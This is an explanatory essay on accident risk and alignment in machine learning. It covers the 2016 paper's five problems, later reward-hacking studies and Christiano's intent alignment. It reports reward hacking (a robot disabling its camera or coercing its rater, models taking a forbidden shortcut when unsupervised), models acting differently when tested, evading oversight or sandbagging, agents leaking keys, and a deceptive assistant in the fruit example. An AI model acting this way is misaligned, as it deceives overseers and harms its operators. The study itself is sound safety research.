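# Accident risk in machine learning: making AI systems smarter and making them do what people want

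## What counts as an accident in machine learning

In machine learning research, an accident is unintended, harmful behaviour by an AI system. This usage dates largely from June 2016, when researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a paper on such accidents and OpenAI announced it in a short post. The post described two tasks, making AI systems smarter and preventing accidents, which meant getting the systems to do what people want. Researchers still disagree about how separate these tasks are. Much of the disagreement is about what the word "accident" covers, which depends partly on how developers build a learning system.

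### Training on an objective function

A machine learning system learns how to do a task from examples, whereas programmers write conventional software as explicit instructions. Most current systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with an adjustable number, called a weight, on every connection between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process in which the network makes mistakes and an algorithm changes the weights to improve the network's performance.

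Developers measure "better" with an objective function, a formal score that training raises. Dario Amodei, who is named first on the 2016 paper, gave some everyday examples in an interview with Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks. Conn (2016) published the interview in *Transcript* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. For a speech recogniser, the score reflects how many words the system gets right. For an image classifier, it is the share of pictures classified correctly, and for the Go-playing program AlphaGo, it is the probability of winning. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and getting feedback on the results, researchers call the score a reward.

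Developers of today's large models use several scores in succession. Pre-training on billions or trillions of examples gives a model a broad base of information. Post-training then refines the model, often with reinforcement learning. The reward may come from human judgements of the model's outputs, or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Each score is a substitute for something harder to write down. A rater can approve of a persuasive but false answer, and a bad program can pass its tests.

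The designer's wish, the objective function and the system's eventual behaviour are therefore three separate things. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind based a classification of safety problems on this distinction in the first post on the company's safety blog (announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). As Analytics India Magazine summarises it, they distinguish an ideal specification (the wishes), a design specification (the blueprint) and a revealed specification (the behaviour). They illustrate this with King Midas, who received exactly what he had asked for.

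The objective a designer gives a system can differ from what the designer wants in mundane ways. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward depends only on the box. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the room also contains electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone. A measure that works under ordinary conditions may also fail once it becomes the target. Bleach use normally rises with the amount of cleaning done, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain.

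*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a notation for this gap. Let Π be the set of policies open to a system, where a policy is a rule that fixes what the system does in each situation, and let H be the policies in Π that meet human and safety criteria. Training favours the policy in Π with the highest score. If that policy is in H, even a fairly crude score can be safe, because safety does not require every gain in score to improve every human value. If it is outside H, training that works perfectly produces a policy that people would reject.

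A system can also fail to follow a sound objective. Amodei told Baum that a speech recogniser trained on unaccented American speakers in quiet surroundings does very well on similar recordings and terribly on accented or noisy ones. The training data did not cover the conditions of use, a mismatch that researchers call distributional shift. Such systems often assign high confidence to their wrong answers, which makes the failure harder to notice. Bengio and colleagues list a further possibility, goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data and applies it wrongly in new situations.

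### The distinction of June 2016

Paul Christiano and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (21 June 2016) that advancing AI requires making systems smarter and also preventing accidents, which they explained as "ensuring that AI systems do what people actually want them to do".

"Smarter" corresponds to what the field now calls capability, which is how well a system can perform tasks, regardless of its aims or what people use it for. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capability similarly and treats alignment, the propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, as a separate property.

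The pairing has a precedent in an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories, including Christiano, observed that AI research had until then focused largely on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". They asked for work on more than making AI "more capable", and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter had a wider scope than Christiano and Brockman's later post, which applied this demand only to accidents. It paired capability with the benefit of AI to society as a whole, and the accompanying agenda, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark first drafted, extends to economics, law and philosophy.

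"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, defines accidents in its abstract as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from poorly designed real-world AI systems. The introduction lists forms of poor design, which include choosing the wrong objective function, being careless about the learning process, and making other implementation errors. The next section gives a description that Amodei and colleagues call very broad, in which a human designer had a certain task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system deployed for it produced harmful and unexpected results.

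These two wordings differ slightly. Suppose a company knows its speech recogniser fails on certain accents and installs it on an emergency line anyway. The resulting harm is unintended and the design is arguably poor, so the case fits the definition in the abstract, but the harm is hardly unexpected, so the case does not fit the broad description. A robot helicopter that crashes while still learning to fly is difficult to classify for a different reason. It is not yet in service, although Amodei and colleagues clearly mean to include such crashes. Definitions in a research agenda should not be read as strictly as legal ones, and both versions agree on the essential points that somebody is harmed and that the designer did not intend it.

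### Harmless failures and failures of skill

Christiano and Brockman do not mention harm in their explanation, so it is broader than the paper's definition. Amodei and colleagues cite an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to produce a circuit that kept time. It instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. The system failed to do what people wanted, but it harmed nobody, so this was not an accident under the paper's definition. The same is true of a game-playing program that wins by exploiting a glitch.

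Researchers have good reason to study such cases, because the same mechanism could do damage in a system with more influence over the world. But a count of unwanted behaviour in laboratory tests is not a count of accidents, and it may be a poor guide to how much harm to expect.

The paper's definition also covers harm caused by a lack of skill. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the process went wrong. The objective may be wrong, so that maximising it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The designer may know the correct objective but be unable to evaluate it often, so the system has to extrapolate from a few evaluations. Or the objective may be correct, but the system may still decide badly because it has too little data, poor data, or a model too simple for the task. More skill would prevent this last sort of accident, but it would not stop the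 robot from breaking the vase, because the robot already scores well on the objective it was given.

A real incident can involve both a lack of skill and a flawed objective. Amodei told Baum that his interest in safety had grown partly out of an episode at Google, whose photo software labelled pictures of people of colour as gorillas. He blamed both the classifier and its training data, which he said consisted largely of pictures of white people. That makes the episode a failure of skill, because a better classifier would have made the error less often. But he also remarked that the network did not know the label was offensive. A score that counts correctly classified images gives this error the same weight as confusing two breeds of dog. No designer who had thought about it would have wanted that, so on this reading the objective was also at fault.

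The episode also raises the question of whose wishes count. Christiano and Brockman referred to "people", while Amodei and colleagues referred to a "designer". The people in the photographs were not the designers and may not have been users of the software either. Bengio and colleagues deliberately leave the question open in their glossary, where the relevant intentions may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

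Later authors have mostly kept the wide sense of the word. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses "accidental" for any unintended harm. It adds that the term implies neither randomness nor a broken component, since a system can carry out its assigned task effectively and still cause what its designers sought to avoid. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses a narrower sense, in which an accident happens only when humans or AI systems cause harm without realising the consequences. It classes a system that knowingly acts against its developer's intent as misaligned instead. If a robot hid a mess from its owner and harm resulted, that would be an accident in the 2016 sense, but whether it was one in the narrower sense would depend on what the robot knew.

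### What the paper left to others

Amodei and colleagues express strong support for work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but set these subjects aside as different problems. Near the end of the paper they list them again, together with transparency and abuse, and note that many of them overlap with accidents. A footnote distinguishes security, which concerns attacks on a legitimate system, as when a criminal tries to fool a face recognition program, from abuse, which concerns attacks that use a system, as when a criminal trains one to break into websites. Later writers usually call abuse "misuse". Both differ from accidents because a person intends the harm.

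Intention does not distinguish accidents from unfairness, since few companies set out to build a system that discriminates. A classifier that works worse for some groups than for others can meet every condition in the paper's definition of an accident, and the photo software is an obvious example. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) credit the 2016 paper with setting the field's early technical agenda, and argue that all research aimed at reducing harm from AI belongs to AI safety, including work on bias and privacy. They point out that the boundaries of a discipline have practical effects, such as whom policymakers regard as an expert. Amodei told Baum that he shared his colleagues' interest in fairness and economic effects, and that research is a process of specialisation. That is a reasonable defence of one paper's scope, but it does not show that bias is a different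 kind of problem from an accident.

### Between machine learning and superintelligence

The paper also had to place its subject within an existing debate. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had drawn attention to the danger of wrongly specified goals in machines far more intelligent than people. Baum (2016) reported that many people in the AI community had reacted badly to this focus, and quoted the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford, who regarded it as at worst a distraction from the problems of existing AI. Conn noticed something similar at the White House symposia on AI that summer, where researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues but kept returning to control, transparency and bias when they described their own work.

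Amodei told Baum that he was aiming for a "middle space" between scattered technical studies and high-level thinking about the far future. The paper says that people can discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, and that invoking them can lead to imprecise speculation. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and described the paper's five research problems, which range from damaging side effects to unfamiliar surroundings, as "minor issues today".

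People on both sides of the debate over long-term AI risk praised the approach. Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic of long-term concerns, said that these were the right people asking the right questions. In a notice also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) recommended the paper on behalf of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker concerned with risks from advanced AI, and adopted the term "accident risk". He disclosed that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisors of the organisation, so his recommendation is not independent evidence of the paper's merit.

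The middle position rests on a claim that Amodei made explicit in the interview. He thought Bostrom's scenarios were what would happen if the same problems occurred in a system more powerful than humans. If he is right, researchers can learn something about dangerous systems from experiments on modest ones. They may learn much less if very capable systems fail in different ways.

### Where the positions differ

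Greater capability alone might prevent accidents like the speech recogniser's, since wider training and a better model would cure most of its errors. It may not prevent accidents like that of the robot and the vase, where the harm comes from what the score leaves out. How far capability alone can remove accidents depends largely on which case is more typical of the systems people use, and on whether a more capable system also becomes better at working out what its designers meant.

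People also disagree about whether anyone can tell a wrong aim from a lack of skill. The classification by Amodei and colleagues assumes that an investigator can locate the fault by examining the objective and what the system learned. That is feasible for an imaginary robot with one hand-written reward, but considerably harder for a model whose behaviour reflects trillions of examples and several rounds of feedback. An observer who sees only the harmful output may have no way to tell which kind of fault caused it.

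The remaining dispute is over whether the model is the right place to look for the cause of an accident. The 2016 definitions trace accidents to the design of an AI system, and the research that followed mostly concerns objectives and training. But people also decided to release the photo software and chose how thoroughly to test it first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that interactions with people, tools and institutions create further opportunities for failure. An engineer investigating a crash would want to know about such decisions and interactions before blaming the machine.

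## The case for accidents as a research problem of their own

Amodei and colleagues accept that accidents happen in almost every branch of engineering. Engineers mostly deal with them project by project. To justify a research subject, Amodei and colleagues had to show that accidents in machine learning have common causes, and that researchers could work on those causes without waiting for more dangerous systems. They made the case through five problems, illustrated with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

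### The five problems and the cleaning robot

Two of the problems, negative side effects and reward hacking, come from a wrong objective. The standard example of a side effect is a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment assigns no value to the rest, so the robot may do serious damage for a tiny gain in speed. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the surroundings may already reflect what people prefer.

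A designer could try to penalise change itself instead of listing every object the robot must not break. The simplest penalty grows with the distance between the room's present state and its initial state. But a robot under this penalty would also resist changes that people make, since these increase the distance too. The designer can instead compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had stood still, but standing still is not a safe baseline for a robot that is already holding a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designer describes the room, because a spinning fan can count as either a constant feature or a continual source of change.

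In reward hacking, a system finds an easy way to raise its score that defeats the purpose of the task. If the cleaning robot earns reward when it sees no mess, it can switch off its camera, cover the mess with something opaque, or hide so that nobody can tell it about new messes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more of them. The robot that breaks the vase still delivers the box, but a robot that hacks its reward in these ways leaves the office dirty. Pouring bleach down the drain is also a reward hack, and an example of what economists call Goodhart's law.

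An extreme form of reward hacking is called wireheading. A physical device computes the reward, and a system that can reach the device can set the reward directly. If a person gives the reward, the system may gain by coercing that person. Amodei and colleagues thought wireheading was particularly hard to prevent.

Scalable oversight is about objectives that are too much work to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but put mobile phones aside. It could ask the staff whether they had lost anything, but not about every object on the floor. The ideal score might be how satisfied the user would be after examining the office for several hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so developers use signs that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot can then score well by hiding the dirt under a rug. In its announcement of the paper, OpenAI called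 the gap between such approximations and what people care about an important source of accident risk.

The task is to train a system well with a few thorough evaluations and many quick ones. As a first experiment, Amodei and colleagues suggested training an agent (a system that takes actions in an environment) that sees its reward in only a tenth of its attempts. Researchers could then check whether it learned almost as quickly as an agent that sees its reward every time.

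The remaining two problems can arise even when the objective is correct. Safe exploration concerns systems that learn by trial and error and so must sometimes take actions whose consequences they cannot predict. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Even a little prior knowledge can help a lot, because it lets a system learn about a danger without having to encounter it.

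Distributional shift affects the robot when it moves to a different workplace. Harsh cleaning materials that worked on a factory floor could ruin an office, and if the office has a dog, the robot may wash it with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted systems that often perform well in new conditions and can detect when they are performing badly. A robot that detected this could stop or ask for help.

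### General causes or careless designers?

Amodei and colleagues argue that wrong objectives have general causes, which make it hard for even a competent designer to choose the right one. This is their answer to an objection they raise themselves, that a bad objective is the work of a bad designer and the remedy is to choose a better one next time. For example, a robot cannot observe the whole office it works in, so its reward has to depend on what its sensors register. Complicated systems also contain more bugs for an agent to exploit. A score can also reinforce itself. If an advertising program displays popular advertisements in larger type, they become more popular still, until clicks are a poor measure of which advertisements are useful.

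None of these causes is specific to one task, which is the main reason for studying them together. Side effects are also common to many tasks. Painting robots and cleaning robots should both leave the furniture intact, so a designer might be able to train a penalty for damage on one task and reuse it on another.

Later experience supports the claim that the failure recurs. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey the problem in language models and in models that also handle images. They write r\*(x, y) for the value that developers really place on an output y given an input x, and r̃(x, y) for the substitute score used in training. The gap between them is

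Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y).

Reward hacking occurs when training moves a model towards outputs that raise the proxy reward r̃ but lower the true reward r\*. Wang and colleagues describe this pattern with three sources of reward. Human raters tend to favour long answers and an authoritative tone, so training on their judgements can reward both whether or not the content is right. A model trained on an AI judge's scores inherits the judge's blind spots. An automatic check of the final answer may score a fabricated argument as highly as a valid proof if both reach the same result. Each source of reward therefore had its own loopholes.

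Wang and colleagues go further and hypothesise that reward hacking is inevitable when developers compress complicated human aims into a simple score and then optimise hard for it. A survey of cases in which reward hacking occurred cannot show that it must always occur. Even if every loophole arises for the same reason, developers may still have to close each one separately. The 2016 paper assumed that general remedies were worth looking for, but it did not claim to have found any. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a later engineering critique, questioned whether such general descriptions capture what goes wrong in real deployments.

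### Autonomy and case-by-case fixes

Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that developers had handled many safety problems with specific rules. For example, a robot helicopter that learns to fly can have a hard-coded override that speeds up its propellers whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. But an agent that runs a power grid or conducts a search-and-rescue operation can fail in far more ways than anyone could list.

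"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) argued that three trends were likely to make case-by-case safety rules less adequate. Reinforcement learning, which ties a system closely to its environment, was showing more promise, agents and environments were becoming more complex, and systems were acting with less human involvement. The last trend matters because a program that controls an industrial process may cause harm before anyone can intervene, whereas somebody can usually correct a speech recogniser's bad transcript.

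Social media gives some idea of what case-by-case repair involves. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes platforms whose algorithms recommend whatever holds users' attention. That often includes conspiracy theories and hate speech, so the platforms have had to keep adding emergency patches. A human employee could have inferred that maximising engagement did not justify promoting illegal or harmful content. The example shows that repair can be continual and that patches may arrive only after the damage. It is weaker evidence that repair is hopeless, since the platforms kept operating with their patches.

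An incident that known precautions would have stopped is poor evidence for a new research programme, however serious the harm. Casper and Mindermann (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They conclude that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. They still see a need for more research, since their report is itself a research agenda with more than 100 contributors.

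### Research without superintelligence

When OpenAI announced the paper, it acknowledged that many machine learning researchers wondered how much safety research was possible at the time. The paper addressed this doubt by proposing experiments. To study side effects, researchers could build a simple simulated room full of vases, give an agent a block to move, and rearrange the obstacles at every attempt, so that the agent could succeed only by learning to avoid disturbance in general, not by memorising where the vases stood. To study distributional shift, they could train a speech recogniser on standard recordings and test whether its stated confidence remained accurate for noisy or accented speech.

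Researchers can study accidents without taking a view on whether machines will ever surpass people. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers, selected from searches completed in November 2023. It found a great deal of practical work on existing systems, and the number of papers published each year had risen since 2016. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh attribute part of this growth to the spread of deep learning, so it does not measure the influence of the 2016 paper. Their search also missed many preprints and online discussions, where much work on advanced AI appears.

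The review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh leaves little doubt that people can research accidents without assuming superintelligence. It is less clear whether the results will carry over to much more capable systems. The largest group of papers they found dealt with noisy data and outliers, a traditional concern of machine learning that is close to ordinary reliability work. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, where their leading examples concern agents that accept correction and agents that can modify their own code.

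### Small accidents and trust

Amodei and colleagues considered small accidents worth preventing in themselves, and added that such accidents could cause a "justified loss of trust in automated systems". On this argument, people would be right to stop using automation that had repeatedly failed them, but would then lose its benefits.

The concern looks realistic ten years later. Casper and Mindermann report that uncertainty about the reliability and security of autonomous agents has become a barrier to their adoption. This gives developers a commercial reason to prevent accidents. It also makes the argument less useful for defending accidents as a separate category, because a company that wants customers to trust its product already has a strong reason to make it work better as part of ordinary development.

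Too much trust can also be dangerous. Arnold and Toner warn that AI systems are so good at some tasks that even sophisticated users may come to rely on them without question. In one of their fictional scenarios, a chemical plant installs a control system that works very reliably for months. A windstorm then disrupts several sensors, but the system keeps indicating that conditions are safe, so the operators leave the exhaust vents open and chlorine gas drifts towards the city. A history of small accidents might have made these operators more careful. They needed a system that could detect when it was unreliable, which Amodei and colleagues had asked for in their discussion of distributional shift.

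### An illustration with two planners

An example with invented numbers shows how skill interacts with a wrong objective. Suppose the robot's reward for delivering a box is 100 minus the number of seconds it takes, while the delivery's true value to the owner is that reward minus 50 if the robot breaks the vase. A weak planner finds only a 12-second route around the vase, while a better planner also finds a 10-second route through it.

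| Planner | Route | Reward | True value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 12 seconds, around the vase | 88 | 88 |
| Better | 10 seconds, through the vase | 90 | 40 |

The better planner gains 2 points of reward, but the owner loses 48 points of value. Its planning is sound, because it found the highest-scoring route. A developer who looked only at the reward would see an improvement.

A designer who thought of the vase could prevent this quite easily. Any penalty above 2 points would make the route around the vase score higher, so the designer would not need to know the vase's exact value. But a penalty of 10 points would fail if the shortcut saved 30 seconds. The designer has to think of the right objects and also value them roughly correctly for situations that have not yet come up.

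More skill can also help. If a third planner found a route around the vase that took 9 seconds, its reward and its true value would both be 91. In this example, greater capability may therefore help or harm the owner, depending on whether the highest-scoring route is safe. The example also assumes that the planner chooses routes by reward alone. A system trained on human writing might have much information about vases, but this would protect the owner only if it affected the system's choice of route.

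### What would a perfect learner still get wrong?

An objective is wrong if pursuing it would cause harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. Whether harm would persist under those conditions is also a rough test of which of the five problems greater capability could remove.

Side effects and reward hacking would remain even if a system learned perfectly. It would still knock over the vase if that was the fastest route, and it would discover that a disabled camera registers no mess. Unlimited data about people's reactions might let it work out what its owner wanted, but that would not change its behaviour as long as it kept maximising the original score.

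Distributional shift would largely disappear, since the speech recogniser's training data would include every accent and the robot's would include dogs. Some shift would remain if the world changed after training.

Safe exploration is a more awkward case. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2026) notes that an agent with full knowledge of its environment could choose the best safe course from the start. In that sense, the problem comes from limited knowledge. But an exploring system has to act to get its data, so assuming it has unlimited data ignores the harm it could do while collecting it. For example, a system might learn to fly a helicopter perfectly, but only after crashing ten times. A better learner needs fewer attempts, and simulators or human demonstrations can replace some of them, but any dangerous attempts that remain can still do harm.

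Whether unlimited data would solve the problem of scalable oversight depends on what the data contains. If it includes a thorough human evaluation of every action, the problem disappears, because it arose from the cost of those evaluations. If the system has endless information about offices but only a few human judgements, it still has to guess which objects people want to keep. More evaluations would not help much if the evaluators could not tell good work from bad.

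### An experiment on the perfect-learner question

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) provides some evidence on how learning affects these different problems. The paper adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, small puzzles that Leike and colleagues published in 2017, in which an agent moves around a grid. In the "specification" puzzles, the reward the agent sees differs from a hidden score that represents what the designer wants. In the "robustness" puzzles, the two are the same, so any failure must come from how well the agent learns or acts.

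The experimenters gave language models the grids as text, without explaining the aims or the safety rules. They first tested four existing models, then trained smaller ones, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion weights, to raise the visible reward on four of the puzzles.

Results on the distributional shift puzzle matched what the perfect-learner test would predict. All four existing models had negative average scores, while training on the task produced clear and steady improvement. The result was different for Absent Supervisor, a specification puzzle in which a short path leads through a forbidden square. The visible reward includes a punishment for using that square only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always counts the violation. In two of three runs, models with 7 billion weights reached about 25 points of visible reward and 10 points on the hidden score. The 14-billion-weight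 model reached about 40 and 25, although its training had not fully converged.

Greater skill therefore improved the hidden score too, unlike in the vase example. But a visible reward of about 40 is roughly the maximum, and the model's hidden score was still about 15 points short. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrower in the larger model, though on these rounded figures it is 15 points in both. The four existing models had gaps of 13 to 18 points, even though they collected very different amounts of reward.

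Çağatan and Zhao emphasise a fault in learning. They think the models are competent enough to find a rewarding shortcut at once, and that training then reinforces it before they have tried the safe route. That would explain why models take the forbidden path even under supervision, when doing so lowers their visible reward. It cannot explain the whole gap, because the shortcut earns more reward when the supervisor is absent, so a model that had explored every route would still choose it.

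In one robustness puzzle, an observer could easily confuse the two kinds of fault. The agent has to cross an island without entering the water. Several trained models headed straight for the water, which ended the attempt early and avoided the small penalty for each further step. This was a failure to learn the task well, although it looks like reward hacking. Reaching the goal would have earned far more reward, so a better learner would have done that. The puzzles are small and artificial, and Çağatan and Zhao call a demonstration with tool-using or coding agents an important next step.

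The 2016 list of accident problems includes some that ordinary progress in machine learning would reduce. Work on distributional shift makes a system smarter in the everyday sense, and so does much work on exploration. Amodei and colleagues also expected one of their oversight proposals to be useful for reinforcement learning, whatever its relevance to safety. Including such work fits their definition of accidents, which is based on the harm and not on the kind of fault behind it. But it means that their list does not divide research neatly into the two tasks that Christiano and Brockman named.

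### The five problems in 2025 and 2026

Side effects were once illustrated with imaginary offices, but AI agents now cause them on computers. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks in ordinary software, includes checks for harm outside the assigned task. In one case, an agent uploaded a code repository but left an access key in one of the files. In another, an agent noted that a computer had about 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

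The remedies have also changed. Engineers can limit what an agent is able to damage instead of trying to define a penalty for change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) treats deleted and overwritten files as a problem of file-system design, and tests whether coding agents can correct hidden damage, such as source files deleted by a routine code check. Casper and Mindermann recommend sandboxing, which means confining agents to a controlled environment to contain their mistakes. These measures don't require anyone to list everything an agent might damage. They work best when the damage stays inside the sandbox or somebody can undo it, which isn't the case when a stranger has copied an access key.

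Reward hacking is now a central subject in research on language models. Much recent work, such as the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), tries to measure it and to make test environments harder to exploit. Reward hacking is also now closely connected with oversight. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies training in which models argue about whether an answer is right and an AI judge supplies the reward. It reports less reward hacking with debate, and contrasts this with related work in which accuracy rose but reward hacking got worse.

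The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed since 2016, when the difficulty was that good human judgements were expensive. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines it as reliable supervision of systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's. This is a harder problem, because spending more time does not help a person who cannot judge the work. Besides debate, researchers now study reward models that help people supervise other reward models, scores for each step of a model's reasoning, and weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls this last approach attractive for both capability and safety, so the overlap between the two in the original list has persisted.

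The evidence for these methods is still limited. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the support for debate is mainly theoretical and that the evidence for step-by-step scores comes mostly from mathematics and programming, where the steps can be checked. It says it is too early to rank the methods for working agents. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites 2025 experiments with four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in strength between the supervisor and the supervised system. All four games succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

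Research on safe exploration remains close to its origins in robotics and control. The method of Wendl and colleagues starts from a cautious policy that developers have obtained from earlier data or a simulator. The agent tries out a new policy, but before each action it adds up the cost of harm so far and a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes that action and then returns to the cautious policy. It may proceed only while

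c + γᵗQ < d,

where c is the accumulated cost, Q is the pessimistic estimate, γᵗ is a factor that gives later costs less weight, and d is the permitted total. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the limit throughout learning with high probability, and they also tested the method on physical hardware.

The proof depends on several assumptions, including a cautious policy that is in fact safe and an environment whose behaviour does not change too abruptly. The guarantee of safe learning also relies on the developers to specify the measure of harm correctly. If they leave the vase out of that measure, the agent can break the vase without using up any of its permitted total.

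Distributional shift has become partly a problem of testing. Casper and Mindermann call for benchmarks that reduce the gap between an agent's reliability in evaluations and in real use, and for evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. Developers of the 2016 speech recogniser could look for the missing accents and add them to the data. But if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, adding more tests may only show developers more of how it behaves when tested.

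## Separating what a system tries to do from how well it does it

A speech recogniser that mishears an unfamiliar accent lacks skill, while a model that behaves well only when it detects a test can behave well but doesn't always do so. Harm from either would be an accident under the 2016 definition, because nobody intended it. In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a narrower category that depends only on what a system is trying to do.

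### Christiano's definition

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, an April 2018 blog post, Christiano calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The alignment problem is then how to build powerful AI systems that meet this condition. Working out what the right thing is is a different problem. An aligned system would try to solve it too, but like a person it might get the answer wrong.

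Christiano compares such a system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. The assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, know too little about the world to foresee an action's bad side effect, or foresee it without knowing that H would mind. They may even build an unaligned AI system while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano uses "aligned" to describe motives, not knowledge or ability, so these mistakes don't make the assistant less aligned, and knowing everything about H would make them better at the job without making them more aligned.

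Suppose the assistant thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H really prefers oranges. Whether the assistant is trying to do what H wants depends on how one reads the phrase. On the *de dicto* reading (Latin for "about what is said"), the assistant is trying to do what H wants, because that is its reason for buying apples. On the *de re* reading ("about the thing"), it would have to be trying to get the thing H in fact wants, which is oranges, so it doesn't qualify. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so the assistant is aligned despite buying the wrong fruit.

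An aligned assistant also has to decide whether to ask which fruit H prefers. Christiano expects it to weigh how much the choice matters to H, how confident it already is and how annoying the question would be. It may misjudge these too and still be aligned. But ignorance doesn't excuse every error, because an assistant that didn't care enough to ask an easy question about something important was hardly trying to do what H wants.

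Christiano had earlier called his subject "the AI control problem", following Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Control includes ways of handling a system whose preferences differ from its operator's, such as locking it in a secure box. Alignment, as he defines it, means avoiding that difference in the first place. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific term "intent alignment", which helps distinguish his meaning from the many broader ones.

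### Why Christiano left out errors of knowledge

Christiano accepted that a broader definition, or the *de re* reading, would be defensible. He liked it less because it would include many problems that he thought were much less urgent and probably needed totally different techniques.

In an interview with Filan, Christiano explained why he thought motives were urgent. Filan asked how a misaligned AI system could be so much worse than a really bad employee. Christiano said the comparison was not a bad one, but people should imagine ten bad employees for every human being, doing virtually all of the important intellectual work. People might not be able to take that work back, because they would have no equally efficient alternative and might not notice that things were going badly until the systems could stop them. He guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes humanity's future 10%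 or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that already allows for the chance that the failure never happens. He did not derive the number, so it mainly indicates how seriously he took the problem.

Ignorant but well-meaning employees could also do a great deal of damage. But they would have no motive to resist correction and would probably welcome it, which is the main reason to expect their errors to be less dangerous in the long run.

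The remedies differ because information helps an assistant do whatever it is already trying to do. Somebody can tell an assistant that H likes oranges if it does not know, but if it is working against H, more knowledge of H's habits may only help it avoid discovery. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) identifies a similar conflict in current research. It distinguishes harms caused by misdirected competence from harms caused by incompetence. Researchers who worry about misinformation may want language models that invent fewer facts. Researchers who worry about an AI takeover may object to the same improvement unless specific countermeasures accompany it, because a more competent model might also be better at evading oversight or deliberately underperforming in tests.

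In the discussion after the post, Christiano partly withdrew his argument about urgency. He wrote that it was bad to use a definition to imply that research deserved more or less priority, and that he should not have written the sentence giving the two reasons. He still wanted a separate word for the problem of motives, so that people could discuss it and compare its importance with that of other problems. He did not think it was obvious that alignment came first.

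### Four cases

A system may or may not be trying to do what its operator wants, and it may or may not be competent. Extending the fruit example gives one case for each of the four combinations.

| | Competent | Not competent |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to do what H wants | Knows that H prefers oranges and buys them | Believes that H prefers apples and buys apples |
| Not trying | Knows that H prefers oranges, but buys apples to earn a commission and hides this from H | Means to buy apples for the commission, orders the wrong item and brings home oranges |

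One aligned assistant and one unaligned assistant give H oranges, and another of each kind gives H apples. H therefore cannot tell from the fruit alone which assistant to trust. The assistant that bungled its order for apples did H no harm this time, but it will cause trouble once it learns to order correctly. The assistant with the false belief would improve if it learned more about H. Greater capability helps the operator when the system is trying to do what the operator wants, but may well hurt the operator when it is not.

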